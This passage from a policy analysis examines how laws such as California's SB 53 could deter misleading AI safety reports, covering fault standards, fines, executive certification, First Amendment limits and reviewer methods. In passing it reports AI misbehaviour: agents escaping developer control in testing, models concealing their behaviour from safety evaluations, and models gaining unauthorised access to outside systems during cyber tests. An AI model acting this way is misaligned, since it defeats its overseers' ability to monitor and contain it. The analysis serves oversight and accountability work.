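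California filed its lawsuit over the attack in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, readers of the system cards would have looked for those incidents in a section on loss of control.

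### Making commitments checkable

The field on departures should list every commitment in the framework that could apply to the model, mark each one "met", "not met" or "not triggered", and give the evidence. In February, OpenAI would have had to mark the misalignment safeguards "not triggered" and explain how it knew that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In September, it would have had to enter a tier for loss of control or admit that it had none.

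The law should also specify how regulators should interpret unclear commitments. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Similarly, a regulator should read a framework as a reasonable reader would have understood it when the developer published it. Developers could still clarify the wording, but the new version would apply only to models they release afterwards.

Developers might respond by promising less. Many frameworks are already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. A company that matched the best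 of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so frameworks much better than the current ones seem achievable.

There is also some evidence that legal force makes companies more cautious about what they promise. Gallagher reports that, to comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The document defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Strict interpretation therefore needs to come with minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. For each risk, a framework should state a measurable threshold, the models it applies to, what the company will do when a model reaches it, and who decides.

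A numerical threshold isn't enough if the developer can still argue about which models it covers. In 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Developers will learn to fill in the form in ways that look good. They might write the same paragraph about elicitation in every report, or choose easy tests and describe them thoroughly. Required fields can't prevent developers from choosing easy tests, but they let the regulator see how hard the tests were. The regulator should revise the form as developers find ways around it.

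A worse possibility is that developers would run fewer tests to avoid having to report failures. The law can reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum set of tests and stating that a bad result is not itself a violation. It should also require developers to report what they didn't test, so that running few tests would look bad for them.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern for some fields in a safety report, particularly those about internal use. For example, the share of computing power that a company devotes to its own models could reveal its research strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or normalised figures and giving the exact ones to regulators or outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest delaying publication of some facts, such as which family an unreleased model belongs to. The trade secret concern is much less plausible for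 the number of times a model failed a safety test.

Publishing a working jailbreak or the questions in a biological-weapons test could help an attacker, and a published test becomes less useful if later models train on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let researchers show such evidence to a confidential panel instead. If even that is impossible, the researchers could mention the claim it supports but couldn't use that claim to argue that a model is safe to release. Under this proposal, reviewers could also reject unjustified secrecy, since researchers could otherwise label awkward evidence as sensitive.

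A reporting law could apply the same principle. A developer that won't show its evidence even to the regulator shouldn't be able to rely on it to support a low risk rating. This would be unfair if the regulator couldn't store dangerous information safely, because the developer would have a good reason to refuse. A small state office may well lack secure storage at first. It could send its own expert to read the material at the company, or ask a better-equipped national body to do so.

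The report itself should be inexpensive for a large developer, which already keeps most of this information in its test logs. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that companies already publish such scores for their main releases. The expensive parts are repeating tests often enough to measure uncertainty and running them at several levels of effort. These requirements should be strictest for the dangers that could kill the most people. Developers below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could report only their tests, the version tested, any departures from any framework they have published, and their redactions, unless their results suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

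## Setting fault, sign-off, protection for candour and penalties

Once a regulator has shown that a report hid seven failed tests, it might order a correction, fine the company or ask prosecutors to charge someone. The options the law allows depend largely on its fault standard, the state of mind it requires for a breach.

### One omission under five fault standards

Suppose a developer's head of safety writes, "The model passed our biological-weapons test," and leaves out the seven versions of the test that the model failed. The table gives five possible explanations for the omission.

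| Why the failures are missing | Her fault | Standards under which she is liable |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the regulator to think the model was safer than it was. | Intent | All five |
| She knew the sentence would mislead, but she only wanted a shorter report. | Knowledge | Knowledge, recklessness, negligence, strict liability |
| A colleague mentioned "trouble with the earlier versions", and she chose not to ask. | Recklessness | Recklessness, negligence, strict liability |
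| She had heard nothing, but she hadn't checked the test logs as a careful person would. | Negligence | Negligence, strict liability |
| She checked the logs, but a software fault had erased the seven runs. | None | Strict liability |

Existing laws vary widely in the fault they require. Rule 10b-5 requires a culpable state of mind, which most American appeals courts take to include recklessness. The EU AI Act's fines for misleading information require intent or negligence. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company that sells shares is liable even for an innocent error in its registration statement, although its directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly.

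The regulator needs to know about the seven failures in all five cases, but it would be harsh to punish someone whose software lost the data. The law should therefore let the regulator order a correction without proving fault. Ordinary fines should require negligence, large fines should require recklessness or worse, and prison should require knowledge. A public correction might damage an innocent developer's reputation, but it can include an explanation that the error was honest.

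Requiring only negligence for ordinary fines also helps when knowledge is spread across a company. The engineer who ran the tests may know about failures that the person writing the report doesn't. If the law requires knowledge, a court may look for one person who knew the facts and was responsible for the statement, so a company could protect itself by keeping its testers away from its writers. Under a negligence standard, the regulator can fault the company for failing to check what its testers knew.

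### What SB 53's good-faith exception protects

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 exempts a false or misleading statement from its ban if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. A head of safety who believed her report without ever looking at the logs acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably. If she privately thought the report would mislead, she didn't act in good faith, even if the statement looked reasonable to an outsider. The exception therefore works much like a negligence standard and is less generous than "good faith" suggests.

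The exception doesn't specify who must prove that a statement was honest and reasonable. California courts usually expect a party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, which would put the burden on the developer. But a developer could argue that an honest, reasonable statement was never a violation, so the state must prove bad faith or carelessness. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one commenter guessed that this would be hard to prove in court. The developer should bear the burden because it has the logs, drafts and emails, and legislators could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the act.

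"Reasonable" is also vague in a field with few agreed standards, since a developer can probably find an expert to defend almost any testing practice. The law could require minimum steps. A developer shouldn't be able to call a statement reasonable unless it has compared the statement with the test records, asked the people who ran the tests whether the statement is fair, and considered the evidence against it.

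The exception covers only the ban on misleading statements. A developer that files an incident report late, fails to publish a required document or departs from its own safety framework can't use it, even if the mistake was honest. Industry groups complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. That seems unlikely, because the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

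A more serious flaw is that the exception removes the prohibition altogether. A developer that honestly and reasonably publishes a misleading statement hasn't broken this part of the act, so the state can't use this part to order a correction. The exception should protect developers from fines but still let the state order them to correct the statement.

### Comparing the fine with a month's head start

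SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty only to large frontier developers. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no fine for doing so.

The Assembly committee recorded that amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed tiers that matched the penalty to the type of violation. The 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum fines the legislature had originally passed, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

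Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For misleading replies to national authorities, Article 99 sets a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. Reporting the seven failures would delay its next model by 30 days while it ran more tests, and each day of delay would cost it $10 million in profit. The half-truth would therefore save the company $300 million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance anyone finds out.

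| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| SB 53 before the amendments | $10 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.2 billion | $120 million |

The company takes in $1 million of revenue every 13 minutes, so California's fine would hardly affect its decision. Even the European fine is too small here. For the expected fine to exceed the gain, the fine has to be larger than

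gain / chance of detection = $300 million / 0.10 = $3 billion

If the chance of detection rose to 50%, a fine of just over $600 million would be enough. Better detection is therefore worth at least as much as a higher maximum fine, and it doesn't make honest developers more afraid of mistakes.

These figures leave out other consequences, such as lawsuits, lost customers and staff who resign over the deception. If the same half-truth appears in a system card, a blog post and a quarterly summary, California could also argue that it counts as three violations, but $3 million is still trivial next to $300 million. It would help more to treat each day as a new violation once the developer knows that a statement is misleading and hasn't corrected it, because that would also give the developer a reason to correct it quickly.

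### Making an executive sign

Executives can leave their company to pay a fine out of its revenue, but they must serve a prison sentence themselves. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress used personal liability to make executives take financial reports more seriously. Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a public company to certify its periodic reports.

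Under section 302, each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also certify that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. Section 906 requires a separate certificate, and an officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

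"To my knowledge" would be a weak promise by itself, because an executive could arrange to know very little. Section 302 therefore also makes officers certify the company's internal controls. They must state that they have designed these controls to bring material information to them, recently evaluated whether the controls work, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An officer who tells staff to keep bad news away can't honestly certify the controls, even without knowing what the news was.

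The evidence on what certification achieves is mixed. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no sign that investors learned anything from the certifications. Hirtle (2006), who looked only at banks, found that share prices rose when their chief executives certified. Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, which makes them the closer comparison with AI developers. But a rise in share price doesn't show that the accounts became more honest.

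*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting judgements but more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. It is hard to separate the effect of certification from that of the rest of the act, or from the scandals themselves. Still, an AI developer that no longer dares to misreport a difficult test might similarly switch to an easier one.

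Proving that a signer knew about a fraud is also hard. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges of false certification under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy blamed his subordinates, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, in a civil suit by shareholders, an Alabama judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A reporting law that relied only on criminal penalties would leave executives like him unpunished.

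For an AI safety report, the chief executive should sign together with the person who leads safety testing, because a chief executive may not understand the tests and a head of testing may not control what the company publishes. Their certificate could read:

> We have read this report. To our knowledge, it contains no false statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. We have set up a process that brings to us every failed, changed or abandoned test, every known way around a safeguard we rely on, and every serious disagreement about the risks. We checked within the past 90 days that this process works, and we describe any serious weakness in it below. The people who ran the tests have read what this report says about their work and had a chance to object. We have attached any unresolved objections.

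Suppose the testers in the running example send the head of safety only final results. She can truthfully say that she knew of no failures, but not that a process brings failed tests to her. If she signs without checking, the company should face a fine for negligence. If she knows the process leaves the failures out, she should face prosecution.

Executives would probably respond by making the managers below them sign too, as many did after Sarbanes-Oxley. People could then end up signing just because everyone else has. The testers' chance to object makes that harder, since someone would have to ask them directly about a specific passage. Junior staff may still be afraid to answer honestly, so the certificate also depends on good protection for whistleblowers.

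### Punishing the developers who say the most

The best argument against heavy penalties is that they fall hardest on candid developers, because a developer that publishes more gives its critics more to find fault with. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had described it, and the Midas Project based both of its accusations against OpenAI on OpenAI's own documents.

Suppose each claim in a safety report has a 2% chance of being misleading despite reasonable care, and that these chances are independent. A developer that makes 10 claims has an 18% chance of at least one such error, and one that makes 100 claims has an 87% chance. Fining every error would therefore give developers a reason to make fewer claims.

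Specifying what a disclosure must contain partly removes the incentive to stay silent, since a developer can't reduce its risk by leaving a field blank. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warned that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The post's author replied that companies must publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. The commenter answered that nothing requires companies to give interviews or write blog posts, so they still have a reason to stay silent there.

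The critic has reason to worry that researchers at AI companies might stop speaking publicly about danger if a lawyer had to approve every sentence. People are also less careful in an interview than in a report that took weeks to write. Outside required documents and replies to the regulator, the law should therefore impose fines only for knowing or reckless deception, though the regulator could still order a correction.

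Developers also need a reason to admit mistakes. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but does not provide leniency for doing so. Industry groups asked for at least 60 days to fix any violation before the state could penalise it. That would be too generous, because the invented developer could publish its half-truth, take its 30-day head start, wait for the regulator to complain and then correct the report without penalty.

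Leniency should instead go to developers that come forward on their own. A developer that corrects an honest mistake within 15 days of discovering it, and before the regulator or an outsider has raised it, should pay no fine. The correction shouldn't count as evidence that the original statement was careless. A developer that knew the truth from the beginning shouldn't get this protection, although a prompt confession could reduce its fine.

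Forecasts need separate treatment because a careful forecast can still turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. A company isn't liable if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

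The two protections are alternatives joined by "or", so some appeals courts have protected forecasts that came with good enough warnings, even if the speaker knew they were false. An AI law should replace the "or" with "and", so that a developer is protected only if it believes its forecast and explains what could make it wrong.

The warnings, like the reasons for a risk rating, have to be specific to the model. Warning that something might happen is also misleading if it already has. OpenAI's view that universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to find was partly a forecast, and it would deserve protection if the card had mentioned alongside it that the UK institute had already found one. Statements about tests a developer has already run are not forecasts and do not need this protection.

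The following rule combines these ideas:

> (a) The regulator may order a developer to correct a false or misleading statement, even if no one was at fault.
>
> (b) A developer that makes such a statement in a required document, or in a reply to the regulator, is liable for up to $10 million unless it proves that it acted in good faith and took reasonable care.
>
> (c) A developer that makes such a statement anywhere, knowing that it is false or misleading or recklessly ignoring that possibility, is liable for up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or three times what it gained, whichever is higher.
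>
> (d) A developer is not liable under (b) if it corrects the statement within 15 days of learning that it is false or misleading, and before anyone outside the company has raised the problem.
>
> (e) A forecast is not a breach if the developer believed it, labelled it as a forecast and stated beside it the specific facts most likely to make it wrong.

Paragraph (c) still wouldn't deter the invented developer if the chance of detection stayed at 10%. The fine would be the larger of three times its gain ($900 million) and 3% of its revenue ($1.2 billion), so the expected fine would be $120 million. The expected fine would exceed the $300 million gain only if the chance of detection were above 25%.

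### What the First Amendment allows

An American developer might also argue that the reporting law is unconstitutional, because forcing a company to publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

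*Zauderer* concerned a half-truth in an Ohio lawyer's advertisement, which said that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose those costs. A rule that a developer who reports passing a test must also report failing earlier versions looks quite similar.

Later cases have made the lenient test harder to rely on. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services, partly because those services included abortion, a controversial topic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation.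 The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on politically charged subjects, but it suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court also blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their products pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court objected to making businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. The court thought the First Amendment applied even though the reports would go to the state in confidence. A drafter therefore can't avoid the First Amendment problem just by making a risk assessment confidential.

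The most important recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws on climate disclosure. A divided Ninth Circuit panel decided it on November 9, 2026. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these disclosures as facts that matter to investors and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it found that requirements to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk were likely unconstitutional.

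The ruling on risk assessments should worry anyone drafting an AI safety law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished past emissions from predictions about uncertain future conditions and value-laden judgements about business strategy. A rating of catastrophic risk is also a prediction, and AI risk has become politically contested too. But such a rating concerns the developer's own product, and SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments developers carry out under their own frameworks. The table roughly shows how the reasoning might apply.

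| What the AI law requires | Closest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test versions, runs and results | A company's own emissions | Lower |
| The developer's existing safety framework | Existing content policies | Lower |
| A rating of the model's catastrophic risk | Climate-risk assessments | Higher |
| Harm from products that other companies build with the model | Emissions of suppliers and customers | Higher |

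Even what the first row covers could be challenged in court. The court accepted the emissions figures as commercial speech because they inform investors' decisions, whereas reports on catastrophic risk are mainly for a regulator. A legislature should therefore also record who else uses the results commercially, which plausibly includes hospitals, banks and insurers that buy or insure AI systems.

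Only one AI transparency law seems to have produced a ruling on this question so far. xAI challenged AB 2013, California's training data law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the disclosures are probably commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, and he thought xAI still had a "distinct possibility" of winning once the court had more evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to apply a more relaxed test to laws that spread accurate information about products.

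Several drafting choices would make an AI reporting law easier to defend:

- **Ask for facts wherever possible.** "How many versions of this test did the model fail?" is safer than "How dangerous is this model?"
- **Attach duties to the developer's own claims.** A developer that publishes a reassuring result can be made to complete it, as the Ohio lawyer was.
- **Let developers use their own words.** They should be free to define "low risk" and to say that they disagree with the state about which risks matter.
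- **Put required judgements in a separate section, and state that the rest of the law survives without it.** In the climate case, the trial court still has to decide whether the valid emissions rules can stand alone. If they can't, the whole of that law could fall.
- **Collect evidence before passing the law.** The Ninth Circuit credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected California's argument about misleading advertising because the state hadn't shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

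Legislators regulating AI could meet that last demand better than California did on climate. A court might want evidence like Zhu's study of poorly explained changes to safety frameworks, although one study may not be enough.

The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend under the First Amendment than the requirement to include certain contents, because a developer can comply with the ban by removing the misleading sentence. The First Amendment also doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But a court might decide that parts of a safety report aren't commercial speech, which would make a fine for an innocent mistake much harder to justify. This is another reason to require fault before punishing anyone.

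xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Judge Bernal's decision on November 18, and the court had not published a ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Until it does, a legislature should assume that its law will face at least intermediate scrutiny, and should be ready to explain why the regulator needs each required field.

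## Spotting a misleading report from the document itself

The recommended fines would deter the hypothetical developer only if the chance of detection were above one in four. A reviewer can start to raise that chance using only the report and what the developer has published elsewhere. These documents will rarely prove that the report is misleading, but they can suggest questions that the developer must answer with either the truth or a lie.

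### Reading a report claim by claim

1. List every claim that could affect a decision about the model, starting with the broadest, such as "the risk is low".
2. Beside each claim, write what an official would believe after reading it.
3. Think of a fact that would make that belief wrong even though the claim is true.
4. Search the whole report, including footnotes and appendices, for anything that rules this fact out.
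5. If nothing does, turn the fact into a question that the developer can only answer truly or falsely.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list typical gaps in the evidence for safety claims, which helps with step 3. For example, if a developer writes that an outside team found that its model gave no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold, a reader needs to know how the team tested the model and why that threshold was chosen. Developers almost never publish either. The eight ways of misleading described at the start are another source of ideas for this step.

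The table applies the procedure to three sentences from an invented report.

| Claim | What an official will believe | What could still be true | Question to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model passed our biological-weapons test." | It took the test once and passed. | It failed seven earlier versions. | "Has this model, or an earlier version of it, failed any version of this test, including versions you abandoned? If so, how many?" |
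| "Our safeguards held in all 50 trials." | The safeguards almost never fail. | The testers repeated a few easy prompts. | "How many different prompts did the 50 trials use?" |
| "We monitor our own use of the model." | A monitor would stop a dangerous action. | Staff read the logs a week later. | "In what share of last quarter's runs could a monitor have stopped an action before it took effect?" |

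The questions are deliberately narrow. If the reviewer asked whether there had been "any problems" with the biology test, a developer that thinks of the seven failures as pilot runs could say no and half believe it. If the reply is about something else, the reviewer should ask again, which the lawyer who questioned Bronston didn't do.

Sometimes a report leaves out a fact about the test rather than the model. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", a claim Redwood Research examined on its blog. Nobody can check a list of unknown propensities, so the claim depends on whether Anthropic's assessment would have caught a badly misaligned model. Anthropic argued that it probably would have. A reviewer should look for evidence of this, such as how often the same assessment catches models deliberately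 trained to misbehave, and ask for that figure if the report omits it.

### What "no failures in 50 trials" rules out

Suppose a model's safeguards fail at some rate p and the trials are independent. The chance that all 50 trials go well is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

p ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

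The true failure rate may be lower than 5.8%, but 50 trials without a failure can't rule out rates up to about that level at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5.8% and the model received 10,000 dangerous requests a month, it would comply with about 580 of them. A reviewer can estimate the limit in their head by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives 6% here. By the same rule, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that failures are rarer than one in 1,000.

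The upper limit is higher if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the testers used 10 prompts five times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given prompt. They have only 10 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. That is why the question in the table is about different prompts.

### What one pass out of eight is worth

The running example assumed that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test, independently of the others. The chance of getting a pass from eight versions then works out as follows:

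Chance of failing one version: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Chance of failing all eight: 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

Chance of at least one pass to report: 1 − 0.17 ≈ 83%

By the fourth version, the developer is already more likely than not to have a pass (59%).

Suppose a safe model passes each version half the time, and the regulator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| What the regulator knows | Chance that the model is unsafe |
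|---|---|
| It passed the only version the developer ran. | 29% |
| It passed at least one of eight versions. | 46% |
| It failed seven versions and then passed the eighth. | 91% |

A reader who sees only "the model passed" will assume the first row applies. If the developer would have kept trying until the model passed, the second row applies instead, and the pass barely moves the regulator's estimate from 50%, while the full record points strongly the other way.

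Real versions of a test usually resemble one another, so their results won't be fully independent. In the extreme case, a model that fails one version fails them all, and the developer's chance of getting a pass to report stays at 20% however many versions it runs. The reviewer should therefore ask what changed between versions as well as how many there were. It also helps to ask whether the developer repeated the version that the model passed, because an unsafe model that passed by luck would fail a repeat 80% of the time.

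The report includes the number needed for the first calculation, 50, but the developer may have left out the eight needed for the second. A reviewer might notice a clue, such as a test labelled "v8" or one whose name has changed since the last report, but a careful developer can remove those clues too.

### How researchers exposed selective reporting in medicine

Medical researchers dealt with this problem by finding a second record. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of trials that covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, then searched for the matching journal articles.

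*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises their findings. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable, of which 22 were unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall.

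Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had reported 47% of the negative trials in a way that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved. In between, journals and lawmakers had begun to require companies to register trials and report their results. Those rules may well have helped, though the study covers too few drugs to be sure.

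Some methods of misreporting drug trials would work equally well in a safety report. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes ten negative trials that became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. Nobody could have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the original 74 trials had appeared only in articles that combined several trials. These articles reported whether the drug worked better than a placebo, the original question, for just 22% of those trials individually. A developer that reports an average score across a dozen biology tests could hide one alarming score in the same way, so a reviewer should ask for each test's result.

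*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) used trial plans as its second record. The team took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared each article with the plan the researchers had published or registered before the trial began. If the researchers openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, since there are often good reasons to change a plan.

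Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 letters, and two of the five rejected every letter they received. A regulator that can order corrections is in a much stronger position than the team was.

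A reviewer can do something similar with an AI developer's safety framework and earlier system cards by listing every test the developer said it would run and looking for each result. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI came from this kind of comparison. But unlike a good trial plan, a framework seldom specifies the exact test and passing score in advance. Requiring developers to list their planned tests would make the comparison much more reliable. The comparison would still take time, as it did for COMPare, which needed one to seven hours per trial.

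### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Unreported attempts have already caused a dispute in AI. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by showing people answers from two anonymous models and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They found these by collecting a sample of the site's comparisons, which again gave them a second record.

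The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena (the site's name at the time) objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' margins of error overlapped. They did, but this supports the researchers' argument, because the difference was probably luck and a company that can publish the higher score gets a better rank from it.

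The size of the advantage is less clear. LMArena put it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and said it shrank as new votes came in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures, but they report them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

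In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised to appeal to human voters. A word like "Experimental" in a model's name should prompt a reviewer to ask whether the public will get the same model.

Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants privately, and only the company sees the scores of those it doesn't release. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish all the scores. If a company releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the model appeared on Arena before its public release, the company must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. The new votes largely solve the problem for the winning variant, as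 repeating the eighth version of the biology test would, but they don't reveal how many variants lost.

### What the developer told everyone else

A reviewer can partly check a report against the developer's other documents. Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to describe every danger, while a page written for customers is more likely to be reassuring. The reviewer can compare the passages after checking that they concern the same model, risk and period.

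Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, is a useful example. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports further statements, two of which appear below.

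| What Anthropic told investors | What it has said elsewhere | Why both can be true | Question to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its ability to measure alignment may decline. | It runs regular evaluations to detect warning signs of catastrophic risk. | A company can test regularly with tests that are getting weaker. | "Since your last report, has any model concealed its behaviour from one of these evaluations?" |
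| Four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. | Its review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. | One incident can involve two models, or the company may have found another later. | "What were the date and the model involved in each incident?" |
| Its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. | The catastrophic risk from misalignment in its September models is low. | The warning is about the future and the rating is about particular models. | "Are you using any model internally without a safeguard that your framework requires?" |

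None of these pairs is a contradiction, and a reviewer who said otherwise would also be misleading readers. Lawyers encourage companies to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, so a warning that something "may" happen isn't an admission that it has happened.

The wording of a reassurance deserves the same attention. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists regular evaluations among the techniques the company "may employ", although the entry itself begins "We conduct". A reviewer could ask for the dates of the past year's evaluations.

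A document's length and tone are poor guides to whether it is misleading. Mills called the share-offering document unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it had little on the risks to people other than investors. These readers could all have a point, but their impressions would not help a regulator decide whether a particular sentence is misleading.

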